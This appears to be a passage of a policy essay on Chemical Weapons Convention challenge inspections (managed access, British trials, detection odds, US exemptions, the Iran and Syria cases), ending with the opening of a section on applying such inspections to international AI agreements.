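A government that withholds access has to offer other evidence. Suppose the chemical complex contains a workshop that makes parts for a secret missile. The government may keep the inspectors out of the workshop, but it then has to make every reasonable effort to show that nobody is producing nerve agent there. It might let them look in from the doorway, or partly uncover a machine to show that it is not a chemical reactor. The treaty also permits other methods, so the government can suggest whatever suits the site.

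The July 1991 proposal let the inspected state decide what inspectors saw. Under the final text, a state that refuses access must make "every reasonable effort" to clear up the suspicion in another way, though that standard is vague. A view from the doorway may rule out a large reactor, but it would not show what was in a cupboard.

The inspectors must also use the least intrusive methods that will do the job, collect only facts relevant to the suspected violation, and discard anything else. The June draft had used the word "evidence" where the final text has "facts". "Facts" sounds less like the language of a criminal trial, and may have suited governments that disliked the accusation implied by a challenge inspection.

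### What happens after the inspection

The team sends a preliminary report to the Director-General within 72 hours of returning to its main office, and he passes it to both governments and the Council. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days after the inspection ends and can identify confidential information that it does not want circulated. It can also ask for changes, but the OPCW's staff decide whether to make them.

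In their final report, the inspectors have to assess how much access and cooperation they received, as well as state what they found. Every member of the treaty gets a copy. This gives governments a reason to grant generous access, because a report listing a dozen locked buildings could make a government look guilty even if the inspectors found no trace of a weapon. The report also protects a government that was open from an accuser who still claims it had something to hide.

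The Council then considers whether a violation took place, but the treaty does not oblige it to announce a formal verdict. Some delegations had wanted one, but others refused, and von Wagner worried that people could misuse a decision as a public judgement. If the Council thinks further action may be necessary, it can take measures or make recommendations to the Conference of the States Parties, where all members have a seat. This flexibility made agreement easier in 1992, but it also means that an inspection can produce a clear report without the Council clearly deciding whether a violation took place.

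### What survived of "anytime, anywhere"

The table compares the final rules with the two American-backed proposals that came before them.

| | American draft, 1984 | Four-nation text, July 1991 | Final treaty, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sites covered** | Compulsory inspection of military and other government sites; from 1986, also of companies that supplied the government | Undeclared sites; a separate American paper covered declared ones | Any site under a member's jurisdiction or control, public or private, declared or undeclared |
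| **Notice** | 48 hours according to Bernauer; 24 hours to entry according to Soviet critics | Probably up to seven days before access | At least 12 hours before the team lands; access no later than 108 hours after it lands |
| **Refusal** | Not allowed at government sites; allowed at other sites | No outright refusal | Not allowed, though three-quarters of the Executive Council can stop a request |
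| **Access** | No comparable right to restrict inspectors at government sites | Negotiated, with the inspected state deciding the perimeter and what inspectors could see | Required within the requested perimeter; extent negotiated, with other proof due for anything withheld |

The "anywhere" part of anytime-anywhere inspection survived best. Article IX gives each member the right to have an inspection conducted "anywhere without delay", including at private factories that could have turned inspectors away under the 1984 draft. The right also extends beyond a country's borders. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that places under a state's jurisdiction or control include ships and aircraft registered under its flag, military bases abroad and occupied territory. On that reading, the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba would be open to a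 challenge inspection. Cuba had told the committee in August 1992 that the treaty would have to take account of the base. The main limit is that "anywhere" applies only to countries that have joined the treaty.

The treaty weakened "anytime." A member can request an inspection whenever it likes, with no quota and no need for approval, and the inspectors can land 12 hours after the notice. But five days can pass between the notice and access to an undeclared site, which is two days less than the United States had probably wanted in 1991 and three days more than Britain had proposed. The words "without delay" in Article IX are hard to reconcile with the timetable in Part X, unless perhaps they mean that the team will set out promptly.

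"No refusal" still applies to the inspection as a whole, so a government breaks the treaty if it keeps the team out of the country or never opens the site. Britain had proposed in 1984 that governments be allowed to refuse and face the consequences, but the final text does not allow this. Inside the site, however, a government may close particular rooms, cover equipment and limit sampling, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to prove its innocence in some other way. The inspectors then have to judge whether the other proof is good enough.

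## How does managed access work on site, and could a violator hide behind it?

British officials began facing this problem at their own secret sites while the treaty was still in draft. In June 1989 William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, gave the Conference on Disarmament a paper on trial inspections at military facilities (Hansard 1989). By November 1990 Britain had finished a two-year programme of six practice challenge inspections at government sites. The defence minister Archie Hamilton said the programme tested whether Britain could show that it was complying and still protect its national security (Hansard 1990). He also said Britain was the first country to do practical work on challenge inspection.

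In July 1990, the United Kingdom reported the results to other delegations in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (CD/1012). That December, *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) described how the inspectors had worked at two nuclear weapons sites. Cooper was a technical adviser to the British delegation, so he was explaining a method his own government had devised.

### What the host can hide, and how

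Cooper thought the host should prepare for an inspection long before anyone asked for one. At each sensitive site, national officials and local staff would decide the smallest part of a missile, aircraft or room that they had to hide. During the inspection, they could start with a restrictive offer of access, which might satisfy the inspectors, and relax it in steps until they reached that limit.

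Some of the methods are ordinary office security, such as locking sensitive papers in safes, logging off computers, and switching off dials and screens that show readings. Locking away radar drawings does little to hinder inspectors searching for nerve agent, but locking away purchase records may hinder them a lot, because those records can show where a suspicious chemical went. In 1990 Canada examined this kind of audit trail in a trial inspection at a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical plant in Quebec, according to a chronology published with Cooper's article, to learn how well the records could prove compliance and how using them would affect the company's confidential information. An honest host therefore has a reason to sort its papers before an inspection instead of hiding all of them.

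Covering, or "shrouding", protects equipment that is too big to lock in a safe. A sheet over a machine hides its details, but inspectors can still see roughly how large it is. This works well when the forbidden object would be much larger than the secret one. A sheet over something the size of a suitcase could not hide a production line, though it could hide a chemical shell.

Samples are harder to control, as the American worry about Stealth aircraft showed. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex addresses this by letting the host restrict the analysis to chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products. The inspectors then learn whether a swab contains sarin, a nerve agent, and nothing about the coating on the aircraft beside it. But a government that invented an agent missing from the lists might pass the test.

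Covering a munition would hide what the inspectors came to check. Cooper listed three ways to find out what a shell contains without opening it. An X-ray can show whether the filling is liquid, since the surface of a liquid moves when someone tilts the shell. Ultrasound travels differently through liquids and solids. Neutron activation analysis exposes the shell to neutrons, making atoms inside it give off gamma rays whose energies identify the elements. Phosphorus suggests a nerve agent, although some smoke shells also contain it, and sulfur together with chlorine suggests mustard. If the munition is a nuclear weapon, the same readings might reveal something about its design, so the host would want to limit how much of them the inspectors could see.

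Cooper called controlling conversation the most prosaic method and the easiest to overlook. An engineer proud of his work can reveal more in five minutes than an uncovered machine. John Walker, a British Foreign Office official, told Tucker's 2002 workshop that a host who does not know an answer should go and find it rather than guess, because a wrong or incomplete answer does more harm than a delay.

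### Letting the inspectors choose

In the early British trials, the inspectors had to fight for access "inch by inch". Sometimes they won a long argument over a building and found it empty. Cooper reported that this usually made them more suspicious and led them to demand more. An inspector may conclude that the host resisted to waste his time while something happened elsewhere, or to gain time to empty the building.

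The British solution was random selective access, in which the host limits how much of a site the inspectors see and the inspectors choose which parts. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the host offered to open 20 per cent of the bunkers in a heavily guarded area and let the inspectors pick which ones. If there had been 20 bunkers, the team could have entered any four.

After the inspectors chose which bunkers to enter, they waited outside while staff went in and covered certain sensitive features. The staff were checked as they entered and left to make sure that nobody removed anything. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors did not yet have portable instruments for testing munitions, but Cooper thought such instruments would have made it fairly simple to show that the weapons' payloads were not chemical.

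The other site designed, developed and produced components for nuclear weapons. The host considered one building there especially sensitive and divided it into about forty zones, some of which did not follow the walls between rooms. It told the inspectors they could enter up to 20 per cent of the zones, or about eight. In each zone, staff covered objects and areas that they considered too small to contain anything relevant to the treaty. A few zones were so sensitive that the host divided them again and offered the inspectors access to a percentage of the pieces.

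One of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, but according to Cooper, the team still could not work out what the building was for or the types and quantities of material handled there. The method also gave the inspectors the initiative, which avoided the quarrels of the earlier trials.

Covers are more important for protecting secrets than Cooper's description suggests, because inspectors can use a sample of bunkers to estimate what the whole group holds. Cooper thought that opening only a fifth of the bunkers prevented them from learning this. But if inspectors counted six nuclear weapons in four bunkers out of 20, they could guess that the station had about 30. The guess might be badly wrong, but a foreign intelligence service would still want it. To prevent such a guess, the host would have to hide the number of weapons in each bunker as well as what they looked like.

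### Does a free choice rule out hidden weapons?

Cooper argued that because the host could not have predicted which zones the inspectors would choose, their free choice ruled out chemical weapons items in any of the zones "to all intents and purposes". The argument's strength depends on how many zones a violation would occupy.

If the inspectors choose at random, and always recognise a violation when they enter the zone that contains it, their chance of finding one is:

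P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

Here N is the number of zones in the building, m is the number that contain something forbidden, and k is the number the inspectors enter. C(N, k) is the number of sets of k zones they could choose, and C(N − m, k) is the number of those sets that miss every forbidden zone. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of finding nothing, and subtracting that from 1 gives P, the chance of finding the violation.

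Inspectors can choose eight of 40 zones in 76,904,685 ways. If they choose at random and the violation is in a single zone, 61,523,748 of those choices miss it, so they have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. If the violation is spread over five zones, only 23,535,820 choices miss it, and the chance rises to about 69 per cent.

Inspectors might enter the right zone and still miss the violation, because it is covered or because they misunderstand what they see. The last column of the table assumes that they recognise a violation in only half of the forbidden zones they enter.

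| Zones containing a violation, out of 40 | Chance of finding it if entry always reveals it | Chance of finding it if entry reveals it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 19% |
| 3 | 50% | 27% |
| 5 | 69% | 42% |
| 10 | 92% | 67% |

Dividing each zone into smaller pieces lowers the inspectors' odds further. Cooper did not give the percentage of pieces the host offered, but suppose it was also 20 per cent. If a violation fitted into one piece of one zone, the inspectors would have a one-in-five chance of entering that zone and, if they did, a one-in-five chance of seeing that piece. They would find the violation 4 per cent of the time.

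Cooper's claim is therefore much too strong for a small violation. Suppose the inspectors arrive believing there is a 50 per cent chance that someone is making nerve agent in one of the forty zones. If they enter eight zones and find nothing, they should lower their estimate only to about 44 per cent. If the work would have needed five zones, they should lower it to about 23 per cent, which is still far from ruling out a violation.

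His argument is more convincing as a point about deterrence. A government with a secret workshop would have to make the offer before it knew which zones the inspectors would pick, and a one-in-five chance of exposure is a serious risk for a state that has signed a ban. An honest government doesn't face that risk, so letting the inspectors choose is some evidence of compliance. But turning the inspectors away would also look bad, and a violator might prefer a four-in-five chance of a clean report to a report that was certain to be awkward.

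Inspectors can improve their odds by using intelligence to choose zones instead of choosing at random. If an informant's description correctly narrowed the search to ten of the forty zones, and the inspectors used all eight choices on those ten, they would find a one-zone violation 80 per cent of the time. The quality of the informant's description would then matter more than the percentage of the building the host opened.

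The host also has an advantage, because it draws the zones. A violator could put an entire illegal workshop inside one boundary, so that it counted as one of forty zones instead of four or five of them. It could also divide the innocent parts of the building into many small zones, so that inspectors would use up their choices on storerooms and corridors. Inspectors could reduce this problem by asking for zones of similar size, but at a secret site they would have no building plan to check them against.

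### Trials in other countries

Other governments followed the British example. France ran its first practice challenge inspection on 6 and 7 June 1990, at an army ammunition depot that it described as "not particularly sensitive". It concluded, among other things, that it needed more trials, and it submitted a report on another to the Conference on Disarmament in February 1991. A trial at such a depot could not show whether managed access would protect a site like the British nuclear weapons building.

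Germany held trials with other members of the Conference at two larger and more difficult sites, a big chemical works and an air force base. Adolf Ritter von Wagner concluded from these trials that challenge inspections could be effective even at very large sites if the suspicion was specific enough and the inspectors had suitable training and equipment (reported in Risse 1992, *Abrüstungskonferenz*, *Vereinte Nationen*).

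Von Wagner's condition about a specific suspicion makes sense because a large chemical works may have hundreds of places to look. A team that knows only that something is wrong on the site will miss most of them, but one with a description of the building or the name of the missing ingredient can concentrate on a few. The lack of such detail would have been a problem at Tucker's imaginary chemical complex, where the informant did not identify the plant.

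A larger inspection team can search more buildings in the same number of days, but the host also has to find more escorts and control more conversations. According to Tucker, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had run trial challenge inspections by 2002. They used teams of about ten people, but a real inspection of a major site could need many more. The scenario for Tucker's workshop assumed 30 inspectors for the imaginary complex.

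The British programme mainly tested whether the host could prove its innocence without giving away secrets. It gave good evidence that a government could protect a nuclear weapons site during an inspection, but much weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a cheat, because the hosts were not cheating. Cooper did not describe a trial in which the host hid a dummy weapon and challenged the inspectors to find it.

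Britain later used managed access in exercises with Norway on dismantling nuclear warheads. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* uses the term for all the planning, methods and processes that allow a host to let inspectors into specific locations. In the exercises of 2008 and 2009, held in Norway, the two countries pretended to dismantle an "Odin class" nuclear weapon at the "Atomic Weapons Laboratory" of an invented country called Torland. The object that stood in for the weapon contained radioactive cobalt-60 (UK government, 2012).

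Norway and Britain also swapped roles, with Norway playing the country that had nuclear weapons and Britain the country without them. This gave the Norwegians practice in protecting secrets and the British experience of having to trust what a host showed them. Because the laboratory and the weapon were invented, a mistake by the host could not reveal a real design. That made the exercise safer than the British trials of 1988 to 1990 but less realistic, since hosts with real secrets are nervous about revealing them.

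### Covers, delay and helpful hosts

The first lesson Walker listed from the British trials was that a host can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Britain had let inspectors into bunkers that held nuclear weapons and into a building where people worked on weapon components. This is important evidence against the American idea of August 1990 that the treaty should limit inspections near certain installations. If Britain could open those buildings, secrecy alone was not a good enough reason for the United States to close its own.

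But "some form of access" may mean very little, such as a look through a doorway or a walk past a row of covered machines. Walker himself said that the access should not be unlimited and that the site needed careful preparation. His lesson shows that a host rarely needs to refuse access completely, but the inspectors may still not see enough to reach a conclusion.

A critic could also object that a dishonest host can use every method that protects an honest one. A sheet can hide a chemical shell as well as a missile part. Staff who enter a bunker to cover sensitive equipment can also cover evidence of a violation, and a check at the door will show only that they did not carry it out. Under the final treaty, the host may already have had up to five days to clean up an undeclared site before inspectors enter.

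Managed access partly addresses this, because inspectors can ask for further checks on a covered object, such as those the missile treaty allowed or an X-ray. A government protecting a missile part may have a good reason to refuse one of these checks, but it can usually accept another. A government hiding a chemical shell would need an excuse for every check that could expose it, and inspectors could report that pattern of refusals without ever seeing the shell. However, an honest government also has a limit, which Cooper advised it to fix in advance, and a refusal at that limit will look the same as a violator's.

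Good relations can also mislead inspectors. Cooper advised the host to be cooperative, partly because inspectors who trust it will handle its secrets more carefully and leave sooner, which gives them less time to learn things by accident. This is sound advice for an honest government, but it is just as useful to a violator that wants inspectors to leave before they reach the building with the evidence.

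In the British trials, inspectors became suspicious when hosts were obstructive, but also when a host seemed too helpful, because they felt it was leading them. A host therefore has to act somewhere between the two, and a government that had rehearsed could do this whether or not it had anything to hide. Walker advised inspectors to look for evidence that confirmed or contradicted the host's account, ask about anything out of place and watch for attempts at evasion. Their 84 hours run continuously and include any time they spend arguing or sleeping.

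How much a violator could hide depends mostly on the size of its operation. A chemist preparing a few grams of a new agent needs little more than a bench, some glassware and a fume cupboard. The work might fit into a single zone, and a cover over the apparatus would look like any other. A few filled shells would be about as easy to hide, unless the inspectors happened to choose the right bunker and had instruments to test them.

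A plant producing tons of nerve agent would be much harder to conceal. It would need reactors, storage tanks, ventilation and waste disposal. These would probably take up several zones and leave residues in the drains outside them. Covering the reactors would not help much, because inspectors would ask about such large covered objects first.

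## Has the compromise worked since 1997?

As of July 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty entered into force in 1997, so no government had needed to use managed access in a real one. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed this to the Executive Council.

Routine inspections have a much fuller record. The OPCW had carried out about 6,600 of them by October 2017, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law student's article published in 2020. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 97 per cent of declared chemical weapons. The treaty has therefore worked well against declared weapons, but its record against hidden ones is harder to judge. The United States also kept trying to limit inspections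 after it had won managed access.

### The Senate and the 1998 law

The United States signed the treaty in 1993 but took more than four years to ratify it. Critics such as Spring told the Senate that inspections would be expensive for companies and could expose their secrets. In September 1996 Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, warned senators about "illusory" arms deals, and the White House withdrew the treaty to keep it out of the election campaign. Dole later urged his former colleagues to approve it. The Senate approved it on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force.

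The chemical industry supported ratification and, according to Smithson, called the treaty's reporting and inspection burdens "reasonable and acceptable". It had not asked the critics for help. Funding did cause trouble that summer, when the United States and Japan withheld money they owed and the head of the OPCW warned that he would soon have to stop inspections. Smithson described the episode in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in early 1998.

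Congress also had to pass a law to carry out the treaty. A first attempt failed in 1997. The second became part of a large spending bill, which the House passed by 333 votes to 95 in October 1998 and the Senate by 65 to 29 a day later. Members were also voting on the federal budget, so these totals are weak evidence of their views on inspection.

The law contained three exemptions, which Smithson traced to the Senate's earlier bill, S. 610. Section 307 of that bill let the president refuse a challenge inspection that "may pose a threat" to American security interests. Section 304(f)(1) prohibited inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis, as the Senate had demanded in condition 18 of its resolution approving the treaty. Section 402(a)(2) reduced the number of companies that had to declare mixtures containing certain chemicals. American officials and industry representatives had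 informally agreed with other governments to exempt mixtures with concentrations of up to 30 per cent. Congress raised the limit to 80 per cent.

The power to refuse an inspection was the most serious of the three. Article IX lets a government protect secrets inside a site, but section 307 let the president keep the inspectors out altogether. Even the American proposal of July 1991 had not allowed that. A president who used this power would still be breaking the treaty, because an American law cannot change the United States' obligations to the treaty's other members.

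The objections to the treaty's inspection rules came from members of Congress who thought the protections were too weak. According to Smithson, the intelligence agencies, the chemical industry and the Pentagon, whose worries about secret sites had led to the 1991 proposal, had all accepted the rules by this time. The Clinton administration played down the exemption, and some officials said that it would guard against frivolous requests or that no president would ever use it. Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican, replied that if nobody meant to use the provision, it "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead".

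By passing section 307, Congress announced in advance that the United States might refuse an inspection, and gave every other government an argument for doing the same. It may be true that any president would turn inspectors away from a truly vital secret even without the law, but a president who did so in an emergency would have to explain it as an exception.

The rules for private property were easier to defend because the treaty's clause on constitutional duties already allowed for them. If an owner does not consent to an inspection, Tucker explains, American officials must obtain a criminal warrant that specifies where the inspectors want to go and why. If a site has three owners who all object, the officials need three warrants. Stockton had hoped that judges could apply a lower standard than in a criminal search. Most other countries do not involve a magistrate at all.

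The ban on exporting samples matters even though inspectors bring a laboratory with them. Participants at Tucker's workshop were told that a team could realistically analyse only five to seven samples on site during a challenge inspection, and that it might not get results in time from any sample it took in the last 48 hours. At an American site, inspectors would therefore have to take their most important samples in the first 36 of their 84 hours or ask the host for an extension. They must also use software that hides part of the results to protect commercial secrets. A full analysis may therefore require an outside laboratory. According to the Arms Control Association's 2004 article *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention*, laboratory analysis exposed Iraqi weapons work with the nerve agent VX that the government had long denied.

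Some American officials suggested giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory to make up for the ban. Smithson thought this would fail, because other governments would have to approve the equipment and were unlikely to trust an American analysis of an American sample. Washington would have been just as suspicious if a government it had accused offered to test its own samples.

### How American officials treated the inspectors

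The OPCW's inspectors expected their American hosts to be strict but professional, since the United States had years of experience with arms control inspections. Smithson's 1999 essay describes treatment closer to obstruction. When the inspectors brought the wrong electrical adapter on one early visit, their escorts would not lend them another or let them buy one at a nearby shop, because it would not be officially approved equipment. On another visit, officials rejected equipment because the label on its seals did not match the name in the paperwork.

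American officials also limited what the inspectors could verify. They wanted inspectors to tag only two munitions in each storage building, and eventually agreed to three. They kept to three even where a building held munitions with two different fillings, though Smithson thought those buildings needed at least six tags. They also refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent, citing safety. In private, they admitted that some containers were not as full as the American declaration implied, so weighing them would have revealed errors in the declaration.

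Smithson relied heavily on anonymous sources, so outsiders cannot check every story. She also reported that both sides admitted mistakes and that the Americans became more cooperative on some later visits. None of this suggests that the United States was hiding chemical weapons, and it was already destroying its arsenal. But inspectors consistently gave it the lowest of their three grades for cooperation, and one person who knew the inspections well said that American officials treated each one like a challenge inspection.

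A real challenge inspection would probably have met at least as much resistance. Participants in Tucker's workshop said that American military sites had given some of the worst introductory briefings during practice challenge inspections, because the hosts tried to tell the inspectors as little as possible. The Department of Defense also regarded the full 108 hours before access as an absolute right, though others disputed that interpretation.

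Smithson warned that other countries would copy the American exemptions, either because they resented a special standard for the United States or because they had something to hide. Early on, Russia and South Korea repeated American arguments for limiting tags and samples almost word for word, India objected to weighing equipment, and two countries told the head of the OPCW that they would also ban the export of samples. By 2004, according to the Arms Control Association, Russia, China, India and even some American allies had threatened to copy the exemptions unless Congress changed them.

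American behaviour was probably not the only cause. Smithson herself thought that all governments tended to avoid the strictest inspections, and some found ways to weaken them without an American example. Germany, France and Japan pressed for a rule letting hosts photocopy inspectors' notebooks, which could discourage inspectors from writing down their suspicions. American behaviour still gave reluctant governments a good excuse, and made it harder for the United States to object when they used it.

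### Twenty-eight years without a request

Governments continued to suspect each other despite the lack of challenge inspections. In the decade before 2025, the OPCW sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and Britain to deal with the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. The OPCW also noted that negotiators had designed challenge inspections for "a different security and political environment".

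Members have also made more use of a milder procedure in Article IX, which lets a government ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another member. Chad, Mauritania and Benin used it to seek an explanation from Sudan in 2025. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records that France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain requested an explanation from Russia on 5 March 2026. Russia replied on 13 March, and France sent the Council a further letter on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

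The Council's report does not mention a request for a challenge inspection, even though the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accused Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals". But the OPCW's last explicit statement that nobody had ever requested one dates from July 2025, and these documents do not show whether any government did so in the second half of 2026.

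Asking for an explanation is less hostile than sending inspectors, and it does not require the accuser to name a site. The accused government also controls the answer. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a government must exhaust all such consultations before it can request a challenge inspection. The European Union disagrees, and Greengarden thinks the EU has the better case. Article IX says members "should, whenever possible" try to resolve their doubts first, but "without prejudice" to their right to request an inspection. The negotiators deliberately softened an earlier draft that used "shall".

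In October 2025 the OPCW's Director-General reminded the Executive Council that only member states could act on allegations of chemical weapons use, and that his staff could not start an investigation themselves (OPCW, 2025). A government therefore has to make the accusation and accept the consequences.

### Iran: suspicion without a request

The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty. In 2000 it alleged that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and held several thousand metric tons of agent, which Iran denied. In January 2002 John Bolton, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that challenge inspections might sometimes be the best way to resolve such concerns, but the United States did not request one.

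Tucker suspected that Washington was reluctant to reveal the intelligence behind its accusation. The accuser's observer can share some information with the inspectors in confidence, which reduces the risk of exposing that intelligence. But the accuser must still name a place, and Iran might be able to work out from that which of its employees had leaked information. Washington may also have had good evidence of a programme without knowing which site to inspect. Even 2,000 tons of agent would fill about 240 trailer-trucks, so inspectors would have had a fair chance of finding it, but probably only if they went to the right site.

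Tucker also mentioned the danger of a retaliatory request. Iran could have responded by demanding an inspection of an American laboratory or air base. The 1998 law allowed the president to refuse, but a president who had just insisted on inspecting Iran could hardly do so without destroying the American case. That exemption might also have encouraged Iran to refuse first. The Arms Control Association argued in 2004 that the United States had weakened the tools it would need against countries it suspected.

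American caution cannot by itself explain why no country has requested a challenge inspection. Cuba accused the United States of violating the treaty at Guantánamo Bay but did not request one, even though it knew where the base was and had no worldwide intelligence network to protect. It may have feared retaliation or a refusal, or only wanted to make a political point.

Timing may also have mattered in 2002. The OPCW was recovering from a leadership crisis, and Tucker thought the first challenge inspection would shape all later ones. A badly run inspection could have damaged the treaty more than a delay would have, so even supporters of the procedure had a reason to wait for a strong case.

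### Syria in 2018: a better test

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013 under threat of an American military strike. On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. They aimed 76 of them at the Barzah research centre near Damascus.

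Paul Walker, a disarmament specialist whom Greengarden interviewed, asked why the United States had not requested a challenge inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. The reason cannot have been to keep the location secret, since the missiles revealed it. Greengarden added that the allies would not have needed to cite secret sources, because thousands of videos of chemical attacks were available. That argument is less convincing, because a video of victims in Douma could not show what was inside a laboratory in Barzah. The allies might still have had to protect whoever told them about the laboratory.

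Greengarden thought a joint request could deal with the threat of retaliation, because Syria would have no single accuser to target. He also expected the Executive Council to stop a baseless Syrian request. Stopping one would have been difficult, because the three-quarters rule that would have protected an American request would also have protected a Syrian one. Syria would have needed only eleven members not to vote against its request, and the United States would have counted as one of them because it could not vote on an inspection of its own territory.

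The fear of an inconclusive result was much better founded. Inspectors had already visited Barzah twice in 2017. After the second visit, in November, the OPCW reported that they had found no chemicals on the treaty's lists and nothing inconsistent with Syria's obligations. A third clean report would have helped Syria and its ally Russia discredit the accusation. Chlorine made an inconclusive result more likely, because it has many legal uses and becomes a chemical weapon only when someone intends to use it as one. If inspectors had found cylinders of chlorine at a laboratory that claimed to make medicines, they would still have had to prove what the cylinders were for.

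Greengarden replied that a clean report would not have proved Syria innocent, and that the allies could have requested another inspection. But each inspection that found nothing would have made the next accusation harder to believe, and a government has to consider this before making its first.

The other available procedures were more useful for establishing that an attack had happened than for finding the factory behind it. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which had been investigating reported attacks in Syria since 2014, went to Douma and concluded that the attackers had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine. But it had no mandate to say who was responsible, and it could not inspect a weapons laboratory far from the attack. A separate investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW had named those responsible for earlier attacks, but Russia had vetoed its extension.

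The simplest explanation may be that the three governments wanted to punish Syria quickly. A challenge inspection could have taken eight and a half days from notice to the end of the visit if Syria had used every delay the treaty allows. The missiles struck seven days after the attack. Leaders who wanted to respond at once had little use for a fact-finding procedure, especially if they believed they already knew what had happened.

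Later events suggest that there was something to find in Syria, though not necessarily at Barzah. OPCW teams visited sites in Syria in 2025, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government. The Security Council heard in March 2026 that Syria may have been required to declare at least two of those sites, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). By then, fighting in the region had put further visits on hold. A challenge inspection in 2018 could have exposed these sites only if another government had known about them.

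Other members eventually penalised Syria without a challenge inspection. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* recounts that they suspended some of its rights in the OPCW in April 2021 and that the Executive Council restored those rights on 9 July 2026.

### Would governments have used stronger rules more?

Stronger rules would have done most to reduce the fear that an inspection would be inconclusive. A 48-hour deadline for opening Barzah, instead of up to five days, would have given Syria less time to remove evidence. Inspectors with an unlimited right to enter rooms and take samples would also have had a better chance of finding any evidence that remained.

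The same rules would have made retaliation more dangerous. An American president considering a request to inspect a site in Iran would have had to expect an equally strict inspection in Nevada, with no right to cover equipment or close a room. Stricter rules would not have protected informants either. Some governments might have made more requests because inspections were more likely to succeed, and others fewer because they had more to lose. For the United States, which had so many secret sites, the risk of retaliation could easily have outweighed the better chance of success.

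In Syria, an imperfect test of strict access, a strict rule did little good when the government delayed and nobody forced it to comply. In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered two inspections a year at Barzah, with "unfettered access" to every building and room. These terms were stricter than managed access. But Syria postponed the first visit, citing security, and the inspectors arrived more than five weeks after the OPCW first notified Syria. They did not inspect every area, and the OPCW did not explain why in its report.

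The inspections at Barzah did take place, however, while no government used its right to a challenge inspection. The Council had put the Barzah inspections on a schedule, so no government had to make a new accusation before each visit or fear that Syria would retaliate for it. This suggests that governments might use inspections more if they were easier to start, even if inspectors had no greater powers on site. But the evidence comes from one unusual country, which joined the treaty under threat of attack, and a powerful state might never accept a similar schedule for its own secret sites.

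### What deterrence leaves behind

If inspections deter cheating, as Bush argued in 1984, a lack of requests could mean that the threat of inspection was working. A government that closed a secret weapons plant for fear of inspection would have no reason to announce it, and if it decided not to build one, there would be no plant to find.

Some evidence fits this explanation. By 2004 eleven countries, including Iran and China, had declared 61 chemical weapons production plants. Some may have done so partly because a challenge inspection could have exposed an undeclared plant. But they had other reasons to be honest, such as the treaty's restrictions on trade with countries that stayed outside it. Libya's decision to give up its programme in December 2003 reveals almost nothing about the deterrent effect of challenge inspections, because it followed sanctions and the implicit threat of invasion,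 and Libya had not yet joined the treaty.

Syria was a clear failure of the treaty, because its government used chemical weapons after promising to give them up. But it is weaker evidence about whether the fear of exposure deters cheating. Assad's forces dropped chlorine from helicopters in front of witnesses, and continued after investigators had blamed his government. A ruler willing to do that has little to fear from an inspector's report. A government that wants to keep a small stockpile secret and stay on good terms with its neighbours may be much more cautious.

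Challenge inspections can deter even a cautious government only if it believes that inspectors might come. Greengarden quotes Tucker's warning that the longer these inspections go unused, the more politically charged the first request will be and the more proof other countries will expect. The OPCW keeps its staff ready, and in May 2025 thirteen inspectors practised challenge inspection scenarios in Slovakia with live chemical agents. Yet at the end of that month, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not told the OPCW which airport or other point of entry its inspectors should use.

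## Would the leading AI powers face the same reciprocity problem?

Researchers who want an international agreement on artificial intelligence have borrowed the challenge inspection, even though no government is known to have used it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for limiting AI or verifying the limits, six of which include challenge inspections. One of the six is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025). Another is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) models the draft's inspections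 on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The argument that the two leading AI powers would repeat the American experience goes like this:

1. A limit on AI development would need some way to check sites that a country has not declared.
2. Any right to inspect those sites would apply to the United States and China alike.
3. Both countries keep valuable secrets at such sites.
4. Each would therefore want weaker inspections of its own sites than of the other's, and would try to soften any rule that treated them equally.

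This does not mean that an agreement is impossible. The United States had the same problem with chemical weapons and still joined the treaty.

### Would an agreement have to cover undeclared sites?

The argument applies to agreements that limit what governments and companies may develop. If the two countries only promised to warn each other about accidents, neither would need to inspect the other's buildings.

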